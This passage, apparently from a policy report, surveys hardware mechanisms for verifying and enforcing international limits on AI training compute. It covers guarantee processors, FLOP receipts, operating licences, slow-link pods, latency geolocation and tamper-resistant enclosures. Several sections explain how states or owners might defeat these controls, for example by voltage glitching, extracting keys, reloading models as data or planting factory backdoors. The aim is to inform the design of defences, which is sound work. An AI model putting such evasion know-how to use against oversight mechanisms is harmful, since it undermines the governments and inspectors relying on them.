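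Petrie and Aarne compared several ways to add these functions. They hoped for an added cost of 1 or 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent where regulation required it, and perhaps 20 percent if leaders were strongly committed.

| Where the checks run | What they can observe | Main costs | Help needed from the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip or its circuit board | Signals inside the chip, memory and traffic | About 4 to 8 years before older chips stop mattering at the frontier | A redesigned chip or board |
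| In a part added to existing servers | Power use, and possibly memory | Extra security for the supply chain; easier to disconnect | Less, though reading memory may need support |
| In a replacement network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly memory | New network and encryption equipment for data centres | Less, but operators must cooperate |
| In new firmware | Whatever the reprogrammed component can reach | Little new hardware, but only the security already on the device | A signed update, and probably much technical help |
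| In software on the host processor | The code and data that the operator loads | Least delay, but no power to enforce | Existing confidential-computing features |

Building the guarantee processor into the chip gives the best security. Tampering with signals that never leave a piece of silicon takes specialised equipment, and nobody can divert chips from the factory before the guarantee processor goes in. But this option would be slow to take effect. Changing all the leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which Petrie and Aarne add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. A state that wanted a slowdown sooner would have to use another option, at least at first.

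A retrofitted part could plug into a spare expansion slot in a server and read the AI chip's memory. This would suit existing chips, including those in countries that cannot buy the latest ones. However, the readings would pass through several other components, so a skilled attacker might be able to falsify them.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Every server already has one, it handles the traffic between servers, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware that can process up to 800 billion bits a second. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. But a network card does not carry all of a chip's traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips are connected over NVLink, while the network cards link the rack to others. A guarantee processor on the card would miss the data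 those chips send each other unless it could also read their memory reliably. The practical solution may be to seal the whole rack and treat it as one large device, but that brings back the problem of repairs.

Controls in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, could arrive much sooner. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, at least one of which can access everything on the chip. New firmware could make the chip stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. The device accepts only firmware signed by its maker, so an outside group could not install it alone. An owner with physical access might also bypass the signature check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment, a well-known attack on devices that lack protection against it.

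Software is the easiest place to start. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been developing ways to record AI training using confidential computing. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the processors sign a record of the software that the operator first loads, and a temporary key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm what ran, but the owner can still run other software without recording it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also did not yet work across several servers, which frontier training would require.

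Software and firmware could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's firmware licence only after receiving software evidence that the owner had kept to the rules. This would let the regulator both limit the chip's use and check compliance without any new hardware, though the system probably couldn't withstand a determined government.

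### Attestation

Attestation lets a rival learn about a device it does not own. The device signs a statement about its identity, firmware, rules or past activity, and the recipient checks the signature against the device's public key. Chip makers already supply tables of these keys. For an international agreement, each party that monitored the factory could publish its own table, and everyone could check that the tables matched.

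The signature shows that the statement came from a device holding that private key and that nobody altered it afterwards. To accept the statement as true, the recipient also has to trust that the firmware reports accurately and that nobody has extracted the key. The statement therefore needs to identify the firmware version, and the enclosure needs to protect the key.

Guarantee processors could combine detailed records from many devices and sign only a short conclusion, such as that a set of chips had obeyed a given ruleset up to a certain date, or that a model's parameters had never left a list of approved devices. The rival would get the fact it needed without seeing the model's design or training data. If a claim were too vague for the processors to check, someone would have to examine the detailed records.

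### Updates every three months

The rules will have to change as AI does, and engineers will find bugs in the first versions, so flexHEGs would need secure updates. They would need two protections that many devices already use. Secure boot lets a device start only firmware with a valid signature. Rollback protection blocks older versions, so an owner cannot reinstall one with a known flaw.

A phone's firmware updates are usually signed by the manufacturer. A flexHEG device could instead require signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorised parties, such as three of five governments. The device computes a digest of the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different parties, and installs the update once the count reaches *k*. Replacing all the firmware might require more signatures than adjusting a number within a set range. An update could also change the list of signers.

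If the devices only provide evidence, updates can be voluntary, because each statement shows which version was in force. If the devices enforce a limit, updates have to be compulsory, because owners would otherwise never install a stricter one. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an update required every three months. If the owner misses one, the guarantee processor stops the chip until the owner complies. One way to do this is with an operating licence that expires and names the oldest acceptable firmware version. The licence can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets data into an isolated data centre but not out.

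The renewal interval determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. Suppose governments lower a compute cap on 1 January. An owner who renewed a three-month licence the day before could keep using the old cap until the end of March. If the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, they would grow by about half in that time. A shorter interval would reduce the delay, but it would also give operators more work and raise the chance that a late licence stops a data centre. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable.

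The deadline also brings back some of the danger that the separate tamper circuit was meant to avoid. Nobody could destroy the chips remotely, but every device would stop within three months if the signers stopped issuing licences. As a safeguard, a device could fall back on basic rules that nobody can revoke, perhaps allowing it to run slowly or in a small cluster. But then nobody could fix a mistake in those rules without the owner's help.

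### Why the design would be public

A government that ran a rival's secret code on the chips in its data centres would risk being spied on, or having the chips shut down by a hidden command. Under the FlexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor and its rules would therefore be open source, so that every party could examine them. This is one reason to keep the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip, since it can then be small and simple, and its design can be published without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets. Engineers could start from existing open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which provide basic security functions for other chips.

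Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to pick chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. Each device could instead contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using reconfigurable chips, whose regular structure makes hidden changes easier to spot.

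The enclosure may be harder to make open. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the highest rating under the main American standard for such modules, and their makers, IBM and Private Machines, had published little about how the protection worked. Makers of secure hardware often rely partly on this secrecy. A treaty partner would want to know exactly where the sensors are, but the same government may also be an attacker who could use that information.

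### The earlier proposals from CNAS and RAND

FlexHEGs build on work from January 2024, most of it about export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had genuine, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already widely used. iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that its data-centre chips have not been compromised. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG reports.

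CNAS wanted to introduce the system in stages. Exported chips would first get a simple licence through a firmware update. Later devices would show evidence of tampering, and eventually chips would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security.

A working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, appeared the same month. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, the paper proposed "offline licensing", under which a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance, and a "fixed set", in which chips could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of others. Both ideas reappear in flexHEGs as the operating licence and the encrypted cluster. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute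 Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas with compute caps in a proposed global "pause button", although they acknowledge that the hardware is not ready to deploy.

FlexHEGs differ from the earlier CNAS proposal, which also included updatable rules and attestation, mainly in what a rival has to trust. The CNAS module ensures that the chip runs approved firmware and software, which then report on the work or limit it, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust the internals of an American chip. A flexHEG interlock sits outside the AI chip and monitors the data using a processor that both sides can examine. Its enclosure is meant to protect the whole arrangement even from a government, and updates can require several countries' signatures. These features matter much more for a slowdown between rivals than for export controls, where the United States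 sets the rules and mainly needs to trust its own chip makers.

They also make the device harder to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. It compares this design with Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of tiny off-switches across the AI chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many, but no common enclosure would protect them. A cheaper choice is to adapt the counters that already measure activity on Nvidia's chips, but these were designed for finding bugs, and an owner could interfere with them fairly easily. The survey suggests using the counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international ones. It notes that nobody has published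 how much sending all of a chip's traffic through one processor would slow it down. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 3 percent covers only the encryption, not the time the chip might spend waiting for its data to be checked.

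## How could such chips verify or enforce a limit on compute?

A cap on training compute applies to a whole model, but thousands of chips may have been used to train it, and each one can count only its own operations. The guarantee processors therefore have to pass their counts along with the data. Petrie and colleagues call the signed record that travels with a result a receipt. If devices A, B and C contributed to a result, the receipts list how many FLOP each one added. A guarantee processor can add up these figures and sign a less detailed statement, such as that training took less than 10^25 FLOP. Only this statement has to leave the data centre, so a rival does not learn how close the developer came to the cap or how many chips it used.

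### Adding up without counting twice

A simple running total counts some operations twice when data returns to a device that has already processed it, which happens constantly in training. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two devices together performed only 3,000 operations.

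Their solution is a log with a separate entry for each device.

1. The operator switches each device off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. It counts operations as the AI chip works, and puts its whole log in front of any data it sends.
4. When a device receives data, it compares the incoming log with its own. It copies any sessions it has not seen before, and where both logs list the same session it keeps the higher figure.

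In the example, the log that returns to A reads "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". A already has its own entry, so it copies only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000. If a device has to send its log before it has finished calculating the data that follows, it adds an allowance for the remaining operations and stops sending if it exceeds that allowance.

Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million devices would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes these devices normally exchange. A full record of every calculation would be much harder to handle, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by a gigabyte every second with 100,000 chips. This is one reason a FLOP cap suits the hardware better than more ambitious rules do.

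The log usually overstates the compute behind a model because it includes everything a device did during the session that could have affected the data. If an owner runs weather forecasts in the morning and trains a model in the afternoon, both count unless the owner restarts the chip in between. The log can also miss work. If a device spends a day generating practice answers for a model to learn from and none are worth keeping, it sends nothing on, and that day's compute is never added to the model's total.

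The guarantee processor can use the same log to enforce a cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and an owner tries to combine one result that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP with another that took 5 × 10^24. If the two logs have no entries in common, the processor calculates a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and blocks the operation.

### Computation disguised as data

Receipts cover only what happens on the devices. An owner could train a model up to the limit, save it as a file without its receipt, and reload it as "training data", which would reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to prevent this.

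One method is an audit to confirm that people produced the incoming data. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the data, a short digest that identifies it, and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and signs a matching hash as confirmation. Establishing that people produced the data may be difficult now that AI writes so much text.

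The other is a delay, under which the device would accept large amounts of data only if someone had published the hash at least three months earlier, for instance on a public blockchain. If every run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP, a developer who smuggled the model from each run into the next would need ten runs to reach 10^27. The nine waits between them would take more than two years. A much shorter delay, even a few seconds, might badly slow a run split between two sites, because the two halves have to exchange results so often.

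A chatbot can answer questions only if small amounts of data can enter without an audit or a delay. The guarantee processor would record these amounts so that they could not build up unnoticed. A typical question is at most a few thousand bytes, whereas a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two trillion bytes at two bytes per parameter.

A similar problem arises when results leave the system. An owner that can export a model's parameters unencrypted can train the model further on ordinary chips or merge it with others. It could also train several specialist networks, each below the cap, and build a system that sends each question to the right one. Petrie and colleagues think work on outside chips is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would, and suggest setting the threshold for releasing models low enough to allow for this. A tenfold margin would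 be a heavy burden on honest developers.

### Compute accounting

A receipt can prove that one model stayed below the cap, but not that its developer has no other, larger model. To show that there is no larger model, a chip owner can produce receipts for all the computation its chips did and compare the total with the most they could have done. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

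Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they could perform at most

10,000 × 10^15 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If the receipts account for 2.4 × 10^25, about 1.9 × 10^24 remains unexplained. That is below a cap of 10^25, so the owner cannot have hidden a forbidden run in that month. But the same gap every month adds up to about 1.15 × 10^25 over six months. The owner could have trained a forbidden model a little at a time, saving the parameters at the end of each month. Six data centres of the same size could do this together in a single month. Inspectors therefore have to link the records over time and across sites. Unless the owner later accounts for some of the unexplained compute, even a small monthly gap will eventually add up to more than the cap.

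Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. If these chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, an honest owner could account for only about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving 1.6 × 10^25 unaccounted for, which is more than the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) avoids this problem by describing the accounting in chip-hours instead. However, inspectors then need to know that no hidden work ran alongside the declared work in the same hours. A guarantee processor could confirm this because it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip.

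A lower cap requires more complete accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train existing models. The data centre in the example could perform 10^23 FLOP in under three hours. Its owner would have to account for 99.6 percent of its capacity over a month to rule out a single run of that size.

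Without trustworthy receipts, inspectors would have to infer what the chips were doing from outward signs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could claim to use 80 percent of a site to serve customers while using the whole site to train one model. Software can often recognise training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that did this with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work.

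### Operating licences

An operating licence limits computation in advance, so the authority does not have to reconstruct what the owner did. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design in which an authority signs a message containing a licence number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The message also identifies the chip, so the owner cannot use one licence on several chips. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot reuse a licence. It then stores the number, adds the allowance to its meter, and halts when the allowance runs out.

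A licence for 10^20 FLOP, like one of Aguirre's keys, would last one of the chips in the example about 28 hours. If the chip's clock runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence would allow 1.5 × 10^14 cycles. The clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, so the meter measures the most the chip could have computed, which may be more than it did compute.

The whole data centre would need about 259,000 such licences a month to run continuously. An authority could hold the data centre's total to 10^25 FLOP by issuing only 100,000 licences, which the chips would use up in less than 12 days at full speed. But the owner could use them for one large training run or a thousand small ones. To limit the size of a single run without limiting everything else, the authority would also need receipts or some control over how the chips connect. A flexHEG device could use receipts to require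 a licence only for computations above a certain size.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a different way to prevent licences from being reused. Each of the thousands of tiny off-switches on a chip generates a random number and requests a licence that is valid only for that number. The off-switch stores no secret key that an attacker could extract, and its allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. The drawback is that the authority would have to sign a very large number of licences. A million chips with 1,000 off-switches each, at two licences a day per off-switch, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work.

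### Small clusters and slow links

Governments could also restrict how many chips can work together. When many chips train a large model, they have to keep combining the corrections each has calculated for the parameters, which is why data-centre chips have such fast connections. The H100's link to other chips is about 14 times as fast as the link on one of Nvidia's top gaming cards, according to figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

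Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the corrections needed for training. If it carried a million bytes a second, a pod generating 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, would use less than half of that. But a full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 23 days to send, and an ordinary training run needs thousands of such exchanges.

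The owner could still train a model inside one pod. At top speed, 128 of the chips in the example would take about 25 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only nine days to perform 10^23. Pods could therefore enforce a cap near today's frontier but not the much lower limits in the draft treaty.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares a fixed pod with an adjustable cap. The fixed pod works like RAND's "fixed set" and makes it awkward to replace a broken chip. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and limits their number, and only an authority such as a regulator can raise the limit. With either design, an owner who managed to tamper with a few chips could use them to connect pods without tampering with the rest.

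Better training methods may be a more serious threat. In decentralised training, distant groups of chips work separately for long periods and exchange much less data. If a developer could compress the corrections to 1 percent of their size, each exchange in the example would take less than six hours instead of 23 days. That might be fast enough for pods that train on their own for a day or more between exchanges. Pods can also generate text for another site to use as training data, and a link designed for text would carry it easily. Aguirre's counting rules would include this computation in the new model's total, but inspectors would need receipts to detect it.

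Even so, slow links are among the more popular ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five included limits on bandwidth or on signal delay between chips, four included kill-switches, and three included licensing through firmware. Inspectors could check slow links by examining the equipment, without seeing the developer's code. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners who can prove that their chips are in small, isolated clusters might not have to account for their work in detail.

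### Location by signal delay

Compute accounting is of little use if some of the chips have moved to a secret site. To check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can send a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

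(200 × 10) / 2 = 1,000 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the possible area larger, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a radius of 1,500 km.

Measurements from several landmarks give overlapping circles, and the chip must be in the area they share. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a cloud machine in which this method ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and accepted the true one. Over long distances the method can often identify the country but not the building. A landmark close to the data centre can give a far more precise location.

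Some systems estimate the distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. This narrows the area where the chip could be, but an owner with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner who extracted a chip's private key could defeat either method by putting a copy of the key in another device at the approved site. Hackers might also tamper with a landmark's clock.

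Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. This is very little for an industry of this size. A chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect theft from a lorry or a warehouse.

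A chip could also enforce a location limit by running only if it got a quick enough reply from a landmark. Whoever controlled the landmarks could then shut chips down by not replying, although chips that accepted landmarks from several countries would reduce this danger. To protect the owner's privacy, the chip could time the signal itself and report only that it was in a permitted area.

### Whose consent would a pause need?

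Governments could use these tools in four ways, which differ in who can end a pause and in what outsiders learn about the user.

| Type of guarantee | How it would hold a pause | Who could end the pause | What others learn about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The owner keeps proving that no run has exceeded the cap | The owner, at any time | A short claim, or detailed records if the device cannot check the claim itself |
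| Binding commitment | The owner locks its chips to the cap for a fixed period | Nobody until the period ends, then the owner | That the commitment exists, and its terms |
| Discretionary licence | An authority refuses to license large runs | The authority, at any time | Which chips need licences and how much computation they request, plus the results of any audit |
| Automatic ruleset | Every chip blocks runs above the cap | The required number of signers, such as three governments out of five | Possibly nothing |

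*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third flexHEG report, distinguishes verification, which shows that a chip owner has complied so far, from enforcement, which guarantees future compliance. Verification alone would not stop an owner that has proved its compliance every month for years from starting a forbidden run the next day.

Only an automatic ruleset could maintain an indefinite pause without anyone's continuing consent. Governments would have to agree to it at the start, but it would then stay in force until enough of them agreed to change it. A licence system would also keep large runs blocked if the authority did nothing, but that authority could lift the pause for a favoured company on its own.

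Even under a ruleset, ordinary work might still depend on the signers' continuing consent, because compulsory updates would stop every chip if the signers could no longer agree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the irrevocable basic rules meant to prevent this could also let chips run particular models that governments had approved as safe. People could keep using existing AI during a pause on training, but governments could not withdraw their approval if one of those models later turned out to be dangerous.

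Binding commitments do not require a shared rule-making body, but two rivals may each be unwilling to commit first. Petrie and colleagues propose that they take turns, each locking a small share of its chips before the other locks more. Each could also promise to renew its commitment well before it expired, so that a missed renewal would give the other side some warning.

A ruleset could reveal the least about users, as Dalrymple originally hoped, but it also gives the signers the most control, since they could use the same update process to restrict other kinds of computing. Verification alone reveals more about users but does not let anyone else stop the owner's chips.

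A ruleset restricts only the chips that contain it. An owner willing to break the rules openly could move its work to ordinary chips, so nearly all powerful AI chips would have to contain one. Any country that can make its own AI chips could also leave the agreement gradually by making new ones without a ruleset.

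## Could the hardware resist a government that owns the chips?

A government that wants to leave an agreement openly can start making chips without a ruleset. One that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to defeat the devices already in its data centres. Owning them is a large advantage, because it can take some to a laboratory, spend months on them, and ruin as many as it likes while it learns. The devices would have to resist their owner, whereas most security hardware, such as the module in a cash machine, protects its owner from outsiders who have little time with it.

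Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers from overt ones. A covert attacker wants to stay in the agreement, so it has to hide the tampering from inspectors and foreign spies as well as defeat the device. An overt attacker has decided to break the agreement and just wants working chips. They expect that a state could put hundreds of people on a covert attack and thousands of experts on an overt one. A company trying to evade domestic rules would be much weaker because it could involve only a few trusted employees, any of whom might report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

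The number of devices an attacker must defeat depends on its goal. One may be enough to steal a model, and a few would allow some forbidden fine-tuning. Training a frontier model on chips with their limits removed would take tens of thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents this as somewhat reassuring, because a state with a specialised semiconductor laboratory could realistically alter single chips, but altering thousands one by one would be economically implausible.

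A single successful break-in could defeat the cap if devices rely on each other's records. A guarantee processor accepts another device's FLOP count if it is signed with the right key. An attacker who extracted one private key might be able to impersonate that device and pass on a half-trained model with a record showing almost no computation. Thousands of devices that had not been tampered with would then continue the training past the cap. Compute accounting might not reveal this, because each stage would look like a separate, permitted run.

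### Evidence, detection and response

Seals that an inspector can check later provide tamper evidence. Sensors provide tamper detection, and erasing the keys or disabling the chip is the tamper response.

Evidence of tampering is the cheapest of these to provide. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

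Suppose a country has 100,000 devices and inspectors examine 300 of them at random each year. If the country has altered 1,000, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

If the government has altered only three devices, the chance that random inspection finds one is less than 1 percent. Random inspection therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against the theft of a few keys. This estimate assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they see one.

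Inspectors could also check whether owners have had a chance to tamper with the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that devices log when they are switched off, that owners explain the gaps, and that failed devices go to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips in large data centres fail all the time, so without that last step an owner could claim that a missing chip had failed when it was really in a laboratory being tampered with.

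Evidence of tampering won't deter an overt attacker, who doesn't care what inspectors find. The device has to detect the intrusion and respond before the attacker reaches the key or the enforcement circuit, which may mean within milliseconds. It can avoid relying on a battery by deriving the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive its key. But this may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, and the key still has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it.

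Designers could also try to stop a chip from working once it loses its key, by encrypting the firmware it needs to start. But a state would need only one unencrypted copy of that firmware to restart all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Enforcement therefore probably still needs a tamper response that physically ruins the chip.

### False alarms and sabotage

A false alarm is a nuisance if it only erases a key. The chip still works, though it can't prove anything until someone with authority gives it a new key. A false alarm that destroys the chip is more expensive. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 individually sealed chips worth $40,000 each, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of destroying itself by mistake. The owner would lose about two chips a week, or $4 million a year, which is small beside the $4 billion the chips are worth. But if each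 enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, a single false alarm would cost $2.9 million.

False alarms that go off together would be much worse than isolated ones. The sensors detect odd voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a failed pump or power supply can cause both across a whole building. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but an attacker could then do more without setting them off. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals, but nobody will know how rare they are until many devices have run for years in real data centres.

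A saboteur could exploit the same weakness. Someone who can disturb the power or cooling might make thousands of chips destroy themselves, which would be easier than smashing them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that self-destruct parts could become a "denial-of-service vector", a way to disable the system. They think an attacker who spends enough energy can destroy any hardware, so the wider network has to survive losing individual devices. The separate tamper circuit that Petrie and colleagues propose would block a remote self-destruct command, but it wouldn't stop someone inside the building.

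Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might also sabotage its rival's chips at the factory, by hiding a flaw that disables them on a signal or at a set time, or one that introduces small errors into the rival's work. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. During a crisis, a government that lost a thousand chips overnight would have trouble telling whether the cause was a broken pump or an attack. Devices that only erase their keys avoid most of this danger, but a state that cheats openly would still have a data centre full of working chips.

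### How good are the best enclosures?

Petrie and Aarne concluded in 2025 that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. At the time, nobody had publicly broken any of the four top-rated security modules on sale, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Public estimates could be wrong in either direction, because makers keep their methods secret and there are rumours of more advanced work inside the US government.

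They also describe hardware security as favouring the attacker more than cryptography does. The designer of an enclosure has to anticipate every tool an attacker might use, including ones that don't exist yet, whereas the designer of a cipher can publish it and let others try to break it for decades.

The standard behind those ratings, FIPS 140, covers small cryptographic modules, and Petrie and colleagues point out that no standard exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Another problem is cooling the chips without leaving an opening for a probe. One suggestion is to blow air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight line into the enclosure, and to use radio signals to check that the foam keeps its shape. Researchers have built a prototype that detects intrusions by radio, but they had tested it only with metal probes. Another suggestion is to circulate liquid in a closed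 loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat through the wall to a second loop outside. Either might work, but an engineering team would have to show that it withstands serious attempts to break in.

Existing confidential computing doesn't solve this problem because its designers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. According to the same survey, Petrie's scattered off-switches probably couldn't be protected well either. Each is limited to about 40,000 transistors, which seems to leave little room for defences against voltage manipulation and against leaks through power use or radio emissions. With an enclosure, engineers can at least concentrate the defences in one place.

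Petrie and Aarne argue that the protection only has to make the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, crediting it with discouraging violations without perfect verification. This is an unfortunate example because the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

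Removing the restrictions from each chip would also have to be very expensive. If it cost $10,000 per chip, a state could unlock 100,000 chips for $1 billion. That is a quarter of what the chips cost, and a state that expected AI to decide its future would pay it. Time might be a better deterrent than money. If each chip took a skilled team a full day, 100 teams would need 1,000 days, by which point the chips would be old and someone might have leaked the effort. But a flaw in the firmware could remove that delay, because the state could exploit it on every chip it owned.

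### Trusting the factory

A government that can't break into a finished device might try to obtain one with a built-in weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture can spread through an entire production run. Each side would therefore want to inspect the design, take finished chips apart, and watch the factory.

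The states that review the design may also have helped to write it, and could plant weaknesses in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state steering the enclosure towards a weakness that only its own laboratories know how to exploit. America's National Security Agency has long been suspected of doing something similar with two encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the parties justify every design choice to each other, so that unjustified choices stand out. Existing designs may be good enough for the guarantee processor's logic and software, since experts can verify those afterwards. The enclosure probably needs a new joint design, because physical protection is a less established science.

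If two blocs can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted. They could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, although this would make cooling even harder. Or each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give both a strong reason to make them well. Making each other's guarantee processors wouldn't work, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

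The next step is to check that factories have followed the design. Inspectors could choose one finished device in every 1,000, test its behaviour, set off its tamper response, and image the chip in fine detail. They would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 1 percent chance of picking one of ten. If inspectors could identify only half of the altered devices they imaged, their chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 would fall to 39 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of ten altered devices, they would have to sample about a quarter of everything the factory made, and the tests would destroy many of the sampled devices.

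Sampling also can't reveal a flaw in the original design, because every device would contain the flaw and still match the blueprint.

The third safeguard is to watch production. Representatives of each bloc could stay on site, and the factory's machines could be locked so that they make no other design without an outside representative's approval. A different organisation would test the chips at randomly assigned sites, and sealed packaging would protect them in transit. Devices would be allocated to buyers at random, so that a state couldn't arrange to buy a batch it had corrupted. An attacker would have to get past all of these layers, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that even an imperfect version of them would probably make the factory a less attractive target than the finished devices.

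That seems right for an attack that needs thousands of altered chips, but it is less convincing for one that needs a single key. If a state slipped ten altered devices into production and bought a fifth of the output, it would have an 89 percent chance of receiving at least one of them. It could then identify any it had received by trying the backdoor on each device it owned.

### Could anyone prove that the protection works?

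Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace such estimates with a proof. They call for formal models of tamper detection and, ideally, proofs that a device would detect "*every* physically possible attack". The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would specify when the device must warn the network and when it must erase its secrets. They also want proofs that the sensors are reliable, because an attacker may try to make them give false readings. Finally, they want chips designed so that an inspection is guaranteed to reveal dangerous flaws.

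The proof would only need to put limits on what a device does, not predict it exactly. For example, an enclosure might have a mesh of wires 0.1 millimetres apart and a sensor that reacts whenever a wire breaks. Geometry is enough to prove that nobody can drill a straight hole one millimetre wide without breaking a wire. But the proof doesn't apply to a much thinner probe, or to a method of reading the key that needs no hole. It also assumes that the sensor works and that the factory spaced the wires correctly.

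Critics of provable safety make this objection in general, arguing that a proof covers only the physics in its model and an attacker can use the rest. In memory chips, for example, the cells are packed so closely that they disturb each other electrically, and certain patterns of reading and writing can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that a program keeps its key secret normally assumes that memory holds whatever the program last wrote there, so the key can leak even if the proof has no errors.

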